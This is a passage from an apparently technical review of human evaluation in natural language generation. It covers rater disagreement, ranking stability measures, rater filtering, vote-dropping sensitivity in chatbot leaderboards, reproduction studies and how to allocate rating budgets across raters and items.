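Both views go wrong if researchers apply them to everything. Treating all disagreement as error can produce absurd categories like the one for violent television, while treating every rating as a valid opinion keeps careless mistakes in the data. Kraus and Kroll make the second objection, although they generally want to keep disagreement. They suggest sorting tasks by how subjective they are. Counting how often a name appears in a document is at the objective end, where any disagreement is a mistake. Saying what an unclear photograph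 shows is in the middle. Recognizing sexist language is at the subjective end because it depends on a person's own experience and beliefs, and they think researchers should keep and analyze disagreement on such tasks.

This rule is sensible, but a single comparison of text generators can include all three kinds of task. Whether a summary gets a date wrong is a matter of fact, whether it misleads may depend on how one reads it, and whether it is pleasant to read is mostly a matter of taste. It therefore seems better to choose a policy for each criterion than one for the whole study. It is useful to check whether a stricter definition would settle the disagreement without changing what the study was supposed to measure.

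If disagreement between raters is error, there is one true order of systems, and more or better ratings should eventually reveal it. But if raters disagree because their tastes differ, there may be no single best system. In the invented example, A is better for 55% of readers and B for 45%, and more ratings would only make the estimates of those percentages more precise.

Differences in taste don't matter when one system is better on every quality. If A scored 6.5 for fluency instead of 4, it would beat B on both qualities and win under any weights. Otherwise, someone has to decide whose weights to use. The publisher of medical leaflets has good reason to insist on accuracy, while a company choosing a chatbot for the public might prefer the mix of weights its customers have.

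Researchers also have to choose between a majority vote and an average when combining ratings, and an average only works as intended if a point on the scale means about the same to every rater. Readers often can't tell which rule a study used, because only about 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' audit explained how they resolved disagreements. Of those, 38% used a majority vote and 24% used an average.

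Researchers can avoid imposing one set of weights by publishing the accuracy and fluency scores separately, along with the accuracy weight at which the winner changes. For systems A and B that weight is about 57%, so A is the better choice only for people who give accuracy more weight than that.

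## What happens to a ranking when the raters change

Because raters differ in expertise, biases and taste, removing some of them or asking other people can change a ranking even if the texts stay the same. The invented example of four raters and two systems is small enough to check every case. Raters 1, 2 and 4 preferred system A by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 points, and rater 3 preferred system B by 0.8. The four could form 15 different panels, shown here with A's average lead in brackets:

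| Panel size | Panels that put A first | Panels that put B first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1-2-3-4 (+0.125) | none |
| 3 | 1-2-4 (+0.43), 1-2-3 (+0.07), 1-3-4 (+0.03) | 2-3-4 (−0.03) |
| 2 | 1-2 (+0.50), 1-4 (+0.45), 2-4 (+0.35) | 1-3 (−0.10), 2-3 (−0.20), 3-4 (−0.25) |
| 1 | 1 (+0.6), 2 (+0.4), 4 (+0.3) | 3 (−0.8) |

Removing rater 1 puts B ahead, and three of the six possible pairs of raters also favor B. Every panel that puts B first includes rater 3, whose strong preference for B outweighs any other single rater's preference for A, and even the combined preferences of raters 2 and 4.

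If each rater had one vote instead, A would win on every panel of three raters, and A and B would tie on every pair that includes rater 3. B would win only if rater 3 were the sole rater.

### Measuring ranking stability

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, turn this kind of check into a number. They take the ranking from the full panel, draw a random subset of raters of a fixed size, and compare the subset's ranking with the full one. Ranking stability is the average result over all subsets of that size:

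stability = average of tau-b(full panel's ranking, subset's ranking)

Tau-b is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. It looks at every pair of systems and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D):

tau-b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁) × (P − T₂))

P is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. Suppose the full panel ranks three systems in the order A, B, C, and a subset of the raters puts A first but ties B and C. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs, and the subset ties the third, so tau-b is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If the subset had ranked them B, A, C, the rankings would agree on two pairs and disagree on one, and tau-b would be (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

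With only two systems and no ties, tau-b is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. In the four-rater example, three of the four panels of three keep the order, so stability is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. It is 0 for pairs and 0.5 for single raters. Larger panels usually give more stable rankings, but here pairs give less stable rankings than single raters because rater 3 outweighs the other rater in any pair.

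A stability figure means little without the subset size, since dropping one rater of 65 will rarely change much. It also weights every pair of systems equally. Six systems make 15 pairs, so a panel that swapped only the top two would still score 13/15, or 0.87, even though most readers care mainly about first place.

A more basic limit is that the subset's raters also belong to the full panel, so their ranking will tend to resemble the full panel's more closely than a ranking by outside raters would. A stable ranking can still reflect a bias that the whole panel shares, since every subset has it too.

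### Can one vote make a ranking unstable?

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that majority voting is inherently unstable when raters disagree. In the method they consider, raters label each text, for example as correct or incorrect, and the text receives the majority label. A system's score is the average of its texts' majority labels. They state that if a single vote decides even one text's label, expected stability must be below 1.

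Raters can disagree about an answer without changing the ranking. Suppose five raters judge ten answers from each of two systems. All five accept eight of system A's answers and reject one, and they accept the tenth by three votes to two. They all accept five of system B's answers and reject the other five. By majority vote, A leads 9 to 5. Some subsets of the raters would reject A's disputed answer, but A would still lead 8 to 5. Every subset gives the same ranking, so stability is 1.

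The statement omits a condition given in the proof outline, that the systems' scores must be close enough for the changed label to matter. The claim holds in a closer contest. Suppose all five raters accept eight of A's answers, and the same three raters accept the other two answers, outvoting the two who reject them. For B, all five accept nine answers and reject one, so A leads by 10 to 9. Of the ten possible panels of three, three include both dissenters, who now outvote the third rater, so A drops to 8 and B wins. A still wins on the other seven panels, so stability is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

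Averaging the marks would not have prevented the reversal. On a panel with both dissenters, A's two disputed answers would each earn a third of a point, giving A 8.67 against B's 9, so the same three panels would still put B ahead. In the four-rater example, the average was less stable than the vote. Majority voting has a particular weakness, since one rater's change of mind can move a text's mark from 0 to 1 but would change an average only a little. Either rule can be unstable, though, if the lead is small enough.

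### Stability in four datasets

Bonagiri and colleagues tested majority voting on real ratings by repeatedly drawing subsets of raters. They reported how far each system's rank moved rather than tau-b. The table gives the standard deviation of a system's rank and the distance between its best and worst rank, both averaged over systems.

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Pairwise agreement | Standard deviation of rank | Best to worst rank |
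|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 53.0% | 0.259 | 1.0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 1.0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of news summaries) | 2 | 169 | 77.1% | 0 | 0 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 2 | 8 | 84.4% | 0 | 0 |

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, and its human ratings are mostly experts' votes between two chatbots' answers. The researchers turned each vote into two marks, one for each answer. By majority vote, the four systems scored 0.791 (GPT-4), 0.781 (GPT-3.5), 0.744 (Claude) and 0.478 (Vicuna). Each system had 160 answers, so changing two of GPT-4's from right to wrong would have put GPT-3.5 first. About 43 of Vicuna's answers would have had to change for it to catch Claude, so much of the movement in the ranking was probably among the top three.

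In the two datasets with the highest agreement, the order of the systems did not change. Bonagiri and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of voting rule matters little when raters agree. That is plausible, but both datasets have only two systems, with wide gaps between them (0.744 to 0.485 for QAGS, and 0.154 to 0.029 for ConvAbuse), so the order might have held even if raters had disagreed much more. The MSLR result is weak evidence in the other direction, since it comes from 39 summaries and only two raters, so any smaller subset is a single rater.

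Majority voting was also quite stable in the researchers' simulations, with a stability score of 0.985 to 0.988. Their alternative, a statistical model of each rater's reliability, scored only slightly higher, at 0.989 to 0.992.

### Removing raters on purpose

Random subsets of raters show how much a ranking depends on who happened to take part. But researchers usually remove raters they distrust, not a random selection, and this can shift the ranking in a particular direction. Removing people who click at random should mostly reduce noise. If the filter also removes people with unusual but reasonable opinions, it removes some of the variation in which systems raters prefer (the rater-by-system interaction), and the remaining panel no longer represents the original pool.

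An attention check is a task that anyone who is reading can do, such as choosing a specified answer. A qualification test compares a person's judgments with known answers before the study begins. Neither requires comparing raters with each other. But excluding outliers, or keeping only the items on which raters agree, removes data because raters disagree.

*GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks its raters with qualification tests and hidden test questions. GENIE ran public rankings for four tasks, including translation and summarization, with crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers needed a long record of approved work and had to pass a test for each task. After that, one in ten of the texts they rated was a hidden test. Half of these hidden tests replaced a system's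 output with a correct reference answer. The other half replaced it with the reference answer to a different question, which looked fine at a glance but was almost always wrong.

GENIE estimates each worker's accuracy from the hidden tests. It couldn't easily have used agreement between workers, because each text normally gets only one rating. The researchers chose one rating per text after rating a single question-answering system on three weekdays. The scores were broadly stable from day to day, and with a fixed number of ratings, they varied less when each rating covered a new answer than when three people rated the same one. Because the test covered only one system, it doesn't show whether the order of several systems would also be stable.

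When Khashabi and colleagues used GENIE to rank 24 German-to-English translation systems from WMT 2021, they removed 5 of 88 raters. Even a few careless raters can supply many of the ratings, since in earlier trials such workers had sometimes done up to half of all the tasks. In simulations based on the WMT data, the method for detecting careless workers found 15% of them after one to four hidden tests, 77% after five to fourteen, and all of them after fifteen or more, without wrongly removing anyone.

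The result is good, but the simulations made the problem easy. The simulated careless workers got at most half of the tests right, and everyone else got at least 95%. The simulations left out workers who pay attention most of the time, who in practice might score 80%.

GENIE's hidden tests also can't correct a preference that careful workers share. The top two programs scored 75.7 and 75.2 out of 100 and the human translation scored 75.2, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. A different group of careful raters could easily have reordered these three. The workers also judged translations against a reference translation, which may have put the human translator at a disadvantage, as in the earlier WMT ratings. Lower in the table, four programs the researchers had built for comparison ranked in the expected order, from largest to smallest, with scores from 70.4 down to 50.7.

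### High agreement, uncertain accuracy

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened Mechanical Turk workers more strictly to find good raters of summaries. They started with 200 American workers, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Of these, 62 failed an attention check, so a good record on the platform did not reliably predict careful work.

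The other workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the article. Only 26 matched the researchers' answers with at most one mistake. These 26 could then take an endurance test, rating 40 summaries for how well they captured the important information, and 12 finished it. The researchers then asked the 12 to score how much the content of other summaries overlapped with a reference summary. Eight completed all 30 tasks within a week.

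The eight screened workers agreed with each other far more than 276 workers who had taken none of the tests did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534 against 0.080). On the endurance test, screened workers even tended to agree with each other more than three researchers did.

The screened workers may still have been inaccurate, even though they had to match the researchers' answers to be admitted. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so they might have matched the experts fairly well or contradicted them. But the point estimate does not support the idea that agreement among raters can substitute for accuracy.

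Zhang and colleagues also tried to clean the unscreened workers' ratings afterwards with MACE, a statistical program that estimates each person's competence from the pattern of ratings. They kept only workers above a minimum competence score:

| Minimum score | Workers kept | Tasks still covered, out of 30 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 | 0.754 |

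The strictest setting produced the best agreement but left 12 tasks with no ratings and an average of only 1.2 workers on each of the rest. Its alpha of 0.754 looks respectable but comes from the few cases where two of the remaining workers rated the same task. The correlation with the experts was also close to zero for workers selected by MACE, at 0.10, and just as uncertain.

### How selecting for agreement removes a minority

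In the four-rater example, a rule that removes the person who agrees least with the others would remove rater 3. The other three all prefer A, so A's lead grows from 0.125 to 0.43 points. The result looks clearer only because the study no longer includes anyone with rater 3's tastes. If rater 3 had preferred B by 1.4 points, as in the earlier variation, the same rule would have changed B's narrow lead to a lead for A.

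Removing rater 3 improves the comparison if rater 3 disagreed because they had confused the two systems. But if a quarter of the intended readers share rater 3's taste, the remaining three raters don't represent those readers as a whole, and adding more raters who pass the same test won't correct that.

Dropping the questions that raters disagree on can also reverse a ranking. Suppose raters compare two systems on 100 questions. They nearly all agree on 60, of which A wins 33 and B wins 27. They are divided on the other 40, of which B wins 25 and A wins 15, all by narrow majorities. B wins overall by 52 to 48, but a researcher who keeps only the questions with high agreement will report that A won by 33 to 27. The dropped questions may be the ones that depend most on taste, or the hardest ones, but users will still ask them.

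Bonagiri and colleagues warn that misapplied models of rater reliability can hide real minority views, and that a more stable ranking isn't necessarily fair. Both warnings also apply to simpler filters.

Independent signs of carelessness are a better reason to exclude someone than low agreement alone. One worker in Zhang's endurance test had unusually low agreement with the others, which prompted a closer look. Timing data justified the exclusion by showing that this person had submitted most ratings faster than anyone could have read the articles. Without that worker, alpha rose from 0.396 to 0.454. Researchers can also easily report the ranking with and without the people they removed, to show whether the exclusions mattered.

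### Dropping two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* shows that removing very few votes can change which model ranks first. In a Chatbot Arena dataset, deleting 2 of 57,477 votes (about 0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another for first place.

The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would most disrupt the ranking. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models and deleted the votes that contributed most. They then refitted the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes and checked whether the order had changed. The reversals they report are therefore certain, but the method can miss others.

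Both deleted votes were surprising defeats for the version of GPT-4 that moved up, one to the system ranked 43rd and the other to the system ranked 45th. In the Bradley-Terry model, a surprising result has more influence than an expected one. If a system has an estimated 95% chance of winning, a win raises its estimated strength in proportion to 0.05 and a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.95, so one such loss can cancel about 19 expected wins.

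Random deletion had much less effect. The researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77% of trials, and in 97% when they removed only 0.1%. In every other dataset they tried, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials with 1% removed.

The two-vote result is therefore a worst case. It shows that the top two models were almost tied, which a reader could also learn from their scores. The researchers also ranked NBA teams with the same kind of ranking model and could change the top team by deleting 17 of 109,892 games. Basketball results don't depend on anyone's taste, so the fact that a few votes can change a ranking doesn't prove that the raters were unreliable.

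The MT-Bench ranking was harder to change. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude at the top took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. The researchers suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions may have helped. The result also depends on how far apart the leading models are, and MT-Bench compared only six models. It therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to the raters.

These are apparently the same votes that Bonagiri and colleagues used, since 3,355 votes at two marks each make 6,710 marks. Yet GPT-3.5 came second by their majority marks, while Claude came second in the Bradley-Terry ranking. One likely reason is that only the Bradley-Terry model accounts for the opponent's strength. The rule for combining ratings can therefore change which system comes second, even when the raters stay the same.

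Ranking by confidence intervals, which allows ties, made the Chatbot Arena ranking somewhat more robust. Changing the group in first place took 29 votes instead of 2. On MT-Bench, it took 92 votes with either ranking method.

A worst case matters most when the removed votes are not a random sample. A language model reviewed the two decisive votes and judged them atypical of what users would prefer. A well-meant rule that discarded such votes could therefore have changed the leader, and someone who wanted that result could have defended the rule as quality control, so it is safer to set the rules for excluding ratings before looking at the ranking.

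### Repeating a study with new raters

The ReproHum project, which involves many research groups, repeats published human evaluations to find out what happens when entirely different people judge the same texts. Removing raters, whether randomly or deliberately, cannot show this. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the fifth round of a related series of reproduction exercises that began in 2021.

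Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that only about 5% of human evaluations come with enough public information to repeat them, or about 20% with the original authors' help. The number of raters was clear in only 14 of a random sample of 26 experiments. Mei and colleagues later measured similar but less severe gaps in reporting.

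Belz and colleagues also collected results from completed reproductions, including some of their own. Every reproduction ranked the systems differently from the original on at least one measure. For 13 comparisons of an original ranking with a new one, they report Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It was 1 in three cases, −1 in three, and between 0.20 and 0.73 in the other seven.

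The three values of −1 are less striking than they look because they probably come from studies with only two systems, where a single swap reverses the whole ranking. Two of them come from a reproduction that changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–10 and used five raters instead of three.

One preference study with 25 raters was repeated with 11. In the repeat, the ranking reversed among native speakers but stayed the same among other fluent speakers. The two groups may have different tastes, but with only 11 people split between them, chance could easily explain the result.

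### Mechanical Turk workers and local raters

Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, repeated a study of basketball reports with two different groups. The original raters were Mechanical Turk workers, who compared parts of each report with a table of game statistics and counted how many facts the table supported and how many it contradicted. Watson and Gkatzia first gave the task to 167 new workers on the same platform, and then gave a small part of it to students and colleagues with experience in AI. These are the average numbers of contradicted facts, where lower is better:

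| Source of the report | Original workers | New workers | Local raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 0.07 | 1.53 | 0.06 |
| Template program | 0.08 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| Macro | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.13 |
| RBF-2020 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
| ED+CC | 0.91 | 1.90 | 0.56 |

The new workers reported far more errors in every source's reports. They hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.12 compared with 0.42 in the original study, and they failed attention checks on 121 tasks, which the researchers had to run again. Even so, only the human writer and the template program swapped places in the ranking, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8. But the gaps shrank, and Macro's original advantage over RBF-2020 and ED+CC was no longer statistically significant.

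The order was less stable for supported facts, where the tau between the original and new workers' rankings was 0.6. The template program stayed first and the human writer stayed last, but ED+CC moved from fourth to second. This order is not really a ranking of quality, since a good report may mention fewer facts.

The local raters agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.65 for supported facts and 0.56 for contradicted ones, and none failed an attention check. Watson and Gkatzia call these results more robust, but the ranking was further from the original, with a tau of only 0.2 on contradicted facts and −0.4 on supported facts, where the human writer now came first. The local raters had judged only two basketball texts per source, though, so the choice of texts alone could account for this. The researchers acknowledge that these averages can't show which system is better. The higher agreement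 shows that the local raters understood the task more similarly, but it doesn't make a ranking from two texts per source reliable.

Comments from the raters suggest there were problems besides carelessness. Some didn't know what counted as a "fact", and many disagreed with the original study's assumption that raters needed no knowledge of the sport. The original study also rejected any response with a count above 20 facts, which filters out people who overcount but not those who enter low numbers without reading.

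### From three raters to twenty

*ReproHum #0927-03* (Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2024) shows that results based on three raters per item can change considerably when the raters change. It repeated a study that had compared the fluency of DExperts, a method for controlling a language model's output, with that of four other systems. New raters judged the same 960 pairs of texts and declared fewer ties than the original raters. The share of votes for DExperts rose in all four comparisons, from 26–37% to 39–47%.

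The correlation between the two sets of four percentages was 0.8, with a p-value of 0.2, and the researchers concluded that they had not reproduced the original result. With only four comparisons, that test was very unlikely to find a significant correlation. Even a perfect match would not pass an exact two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The low agreement among raters is better evidence of a problem. The average alpha was 0.13, and when seven raters repeated the task about a month later, their consistency with their own earlier answers was only 0.46.

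Dinkar and colleagues then increased the panel from 3 to 20 people for 120 of the pairs, and the comparison between DExperts and a system called DAPT reversed. Some of the reversal may be due to the choice of pairs, because the researchers had picked batches where agreement was unusually high or low. The agreement figures were also unstable. Alpha rose from −0.08 to 0.17 in one batch and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. With three raters, a batch can show unusually high or low agreement mostly by chance.

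### An order that held

Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, reproduced a system ranking with only three raters in each study. Raters ranked three explanations of why a claim was true or false by how well they covered the important points. One explanation was written by a person, one by a program trained to check claims and explain them at the same time, and one by a program trained to write explanations separately.

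Loakman and Lin had three doctoral students with experience of fact-checking tasks judge explanations for 40 claims. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

| Raters | Human | Joint program | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| New panel | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |
| New rater 1 | 1.43 | 2.08 | 2.43 |
| New rater 2 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| New rater 3 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.88 |

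The overall order stayed the same, although agreement in the new panel was modest (alpha = 0.35). Any two of the new raters would have produced the same order, so stability for pairs is 1. For single raters it is 0.78, because rater 2 alone would have put the joint program first, ahead of the human. Raters 2 and 3 together give the human a fragile lead of only 0.035 over the joint program. The order of the two programs is more secure, because all six raters, original and new, ranked the joint program above the separate one.

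## How many raters and texts a comparison needs, and who should rate what

A researcher who can afford 600 ratings could hire six people or thirty, and could use 600 different items or have three people rate each of 200. These plans cost roughly the same, but chance affects the ranking much more in some than in others.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose a rater scores the texts that systems A and B wrote for the same item, and we subtract B's score from A's. In the additive model of a rating, the rater's severity cancels, which leaves:

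difference = true gap + rater's leaning + item effect + residual

The leaning is how much more this rater favors A than the average rater in the pool does. The item effect is how much better A does against B on this input than usual. The residual is the remaining noise.

Now let R raters judge M such pairs of texts, drawn from N items. The raters share the work equally, and each item gets the same number of ratings. Each rater supplies M/R of the differences, so each leaning has a weight of 1/R in the overall average. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a weight of 1/R divides a leaning's variance by R². Adding up R independent leanings gives R × rater variance / R², which is rater variance / R. The same reasoning works for the items and the residuals:

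variance of the mean difference = rater variance / R + item variance / N + residual variance / M

The table applies this formula to three ways of collecting 600 rated pairs, using invented variances of 0.04 for raters, 0.5 for items and 1.0 for the residual.

| Design | Rater term | Item term | Residual term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 raters, 600 items rated once | 0.00667 | 0.00083 | 0.00167 | 0.0092 |
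| 6 raters, 200 items rated three times | 0.00667 | 0.00250 | 0.00167 | 0.0108 |
| 30 raters, 600 items rated once | 0.00133 | 0.00083 | 0.00167 | 0.0038 |

Raters vary much less than items in this example, but with only six raters, their leanings still cause most of the error. If A is really better by 0.1 points and the errors follow a normal curve, A will come out ahead in about 85% of studies with six raters and 600 items. With 200 items the figure is 83%, and with thirty raters it is 95%.

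With six raters, the variance cannot fall below 0.0067 however many items they judge, because extra items do not reduce the rater term. Having them judge 6,000 items instead of 600 would make the study cost ten times as much and lower the variance only from 0.0092 to 0.0069.

If the number of raters and the total number of ratings are fixed, rating the same item again only makes the item term larger. Repeats still make sense if new items are scarce or the study needs an accurate score for each text. Thirty raters take longer to recruit and train than six, and some specialist fields may not have thirty qualified people available.

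### Treating the raters as a sample

Most researchers use a significance test to check whether a system's lead could be due to chance. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so equally good systems should produce a "significant" difference in only 5% of studies.

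A standard test assumes that the 600 differences in the example are independent. With six raters, each rater's leaning affects 100 of the differences, so they are not independent. The test would estimate the variance of the mean at about 0.0026, but the true variance is 0.0092. If the systems were equally good, about 30% of studies with six raters would report a significant difference, as would about 11% of studies with thirty.

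Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found the same problem using real ratings. They had crowd workers judge summaries of 100 news articles by four programs and a human writer, for coherence in one task and for repetition in another. Each task had 60 workers, and three of them judged each summary. They then fitted a mixed-effects model to estimate how much raters differ in harshness and in which systems they prefer, and used it to simulate ratings of equally good systems. When three raters judged all 100 articles, standard tests wrongly found a significant difference in about 40% of trials. Even with 60 raters, the rate was about three percentage points too high.

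Researchers can avoid these false alarms by using the mixed-effects model for the test itself. They can also give each group of raters its own block of articles and count each block's average as a single observation, but they have to plan this before collecting ratings. Both methods make it harder to find real differences when there are few raters. This is appropriate because three people provide little evidence about raters in general. In simulations with a fixed budget, studies with one judgment per summary detected real differences more often than studies with several per summary.

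Readers often can't tell whether a published study has this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019, and only 26 fully described who judged what. For example, a study that reports only that 100 summaries received three judgments each could have used anywhere from three to 300 raters.

Their own results show that a large panel can compare systems reliably even if individual judgments are noisy. They repeatedly split the data into two halves with no raters or articles in common and compared the systems' average scores. The correlation between the halves was between 0.91 and 0.98, although Krippendorff's alpha for single summaries was only 0.18 to 0.43. The summaries came from only five sources, some of them far apart in quality, and the halves would have agreed less if the sources had been closer in quality.

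Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, reanalyzed their own study and found that its ranking of models depended on which raters were included. Eight language models had summarized the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers had scored every summary. An ordinary test found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but when Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample, none of the differences was significant. Removing one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another. This was partly because one rater gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, while another gave slightly less.

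A test based on three raters can detect only very large and consistent differences, so this result doesn't show that the models were equally good. Emoji strings are also an unusual kind of text, and raters might agree more about ordinary prose.

Sadab and Sakhawat also estimated how many raters the ranking would need, using a reliability coefficient:

reliability = system variance / (system variance + error variance)

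The error variance consists of rater, item and residual terms like those above. The three raters reached a reliability of 0.34. With three raters, no number of sentences would raise it to the usual target of 0.8, but 27 raters judging the same 290 sentences would. Even 27 is probably too few, because the calculation seems to treat the whole spread of the models' averages as real differences between the models, yet the raters' leanings alone would be expected to produce a larger spread than the one observed.

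*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, suggests even larger panels. To reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the full study's ranking, smaller panels needed about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven, along with 500 to 1,000 sentences. These panels came from the same pool as the full ranking, which makes a close match more likely. The numbers also aren't a general rule, because separating two similar systems takes far more ratings than separating two very different ones.

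### Which texts should each rater get?

Riley and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work among raters, using nearly 140,000 segment ratings by professional translators. The ratings covered 181 documents, translated by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese (each set includes a human translation). Seven raters worked on the German translations and six on the Chinese, with three marking errors in every translation of a given document.

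Because each translation had three ratings, Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by choosing which rater's marks to use for each one. They compared these simulated studies using a measure they call stable ranking probability (SRP). For n studies with the same design:

SRP = sum of SR(e₁, e₂) over all ordered pairs of studies / (n × (n − 1))

SR(e₁, e₂) is 1 if every system that is significantly better than another in study e₁ also has the better average in study e₂, and 0 otherwise. The difference doesn't have to be significant in e₂.

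Take three small studies of systems A, B and C:

| Study | Order | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A over B, A over C |
| 2 | A, C, B | A over B |
| 3 | B, A, C | B over C |

Studies 1 and 2 support each other's significant differences, which makes two successes. Study 1 also supports study 3's result, because both put B ahead of C. The other three ordered pairs fail. Study 3 puts B ahead of A, contrary to studies 1 and 2, and study 2 puts C ahead of B, contrary to study 3. The SRP is 3/6, or 0.5.

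SRP is strict, since one reversed pair of systems makes the whole comparison fail. Riley and colleagues preferred it to Kendall's tau because many of their systems were so far apart that almost any study would rank them correctly, and those easy pairs dominate an average over all pairs. A weakness of SRP is that a study with no significant differences passes automatically. That was probably rare here, because the gaps were large enough for almost every simulated study to find a significant difference.

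Stability depended most on how the researchers grouped the translations. It was far higher when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document than when assignment was unrestricted, and roughly double for German. Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, but of different documents, also helped a great deal, though usually less than keeping each document with one rater, as the additive model predicts.

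Dividing the work equally among raters increased stability for German but reduced it for Chinese. The variance formula predicts only the German result. If raters do unequal shares of the work, the rater term becomes the rater variance times the sum of the squared shares. Suppose one of six raters does half the work and the others do a tenth each. The sum is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30, so the study has as much rater error as one with about 3.3 raters doing equal shares.

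Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to the fact that the Chinese raters often disagreed about single documents but mostly agreed about the overall order of the systems. A rater who judged nearly half of all the documents therefore produced much the same ranking as any other rater would have. When three raters split that half, the result depended more on who got which document. The German raters agreed less about the overall order, so relying heavily on one of them was riskier.

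The way the researchers collected the Chinese ratings may also have exaggerated the advantage of unequal workloads. One group of three raters judged half the documents, and a different group of three judged the rest. If a simulated study assigns one rater to each half, only nine combinations of raters are possible, so about one in nine pairs of simulated studies would use almost identical ratings and agree automatically. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on single documents.

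They also tested whether adjusting the scores helps. The best method was to convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the rater's own average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. If a rater's average is 3 error points and the standard deviation is 2, a translation with 7 points gets a z-score of 2. This makes a harsh rater's scores comparable with a lenient one's, but it doesn't remove a preference for one system. The gain was modest when each rater already had all the translations of a document and an equal share of the work. It was much larger in studies that broke either rule. (More elaborate corrections estimate each rater's severity with a statistical model.)

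Finally, Riley and colleagues compared rating each translation once with rating half as many documents twice. For both languages, rating more documents once gave more stable rankings.

All the simulated studies drew on the same three raters for each document, so repeating a study with entirely new raters would probably give less stable results.

### When many ratings per item are better

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give what looks like the opposite advice. They recommend shifting the budget toward fewer items with more ratings each, in some cases as many as 100. Even with 1,000 items, their simulations needed at least 25 ratings per item to show a significant difference on one common measure.

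In the study by Homan and colleagues, raters labeled existing texts, such as social media comments, for toxicity or offensiveness, rather than comparing generated ones. The researchers asked which of two models came closer to the human labels. They simulated one model whose labels followed the same distribution as people's and another whose labels departed from it slightly, then checked how easily a test could tell the two apart.

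Whether it was better to add items or ratings per item depended on the measure. More ratings per item helped most for measuring the average distance between a model's mean label for an item and the human mean, while more items helped most for measuring the share of items on which each model came closer to the human mean.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to categorical labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". On every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise using more items to check whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

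An invented example shows why a range of opinion takes so many ratings. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic. Model A predicts 60%, which is exactly right, and model B predicts 80%. If researchers ask only one person, the observed share is either 100% or 0%, and these are the average errors they can expect:

| Ratings per comment | Model A's average error | Model B's average error |
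|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.20 |

With one rating per comment, the worse model looks better. Adding more comments of the same kind would make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. A mean rating avoids this problem because random errors cancel over many items.

The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they had different goals. Riley's group wanted to rank systems by their average score, so the translators' scores for any one document mattered only as part of that average. Homan's group wanted to measure how well models reproduce people's disagreement about each item, which required enough ratings per item to show that disagreement. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the best use of a rating budget depends on the objective.

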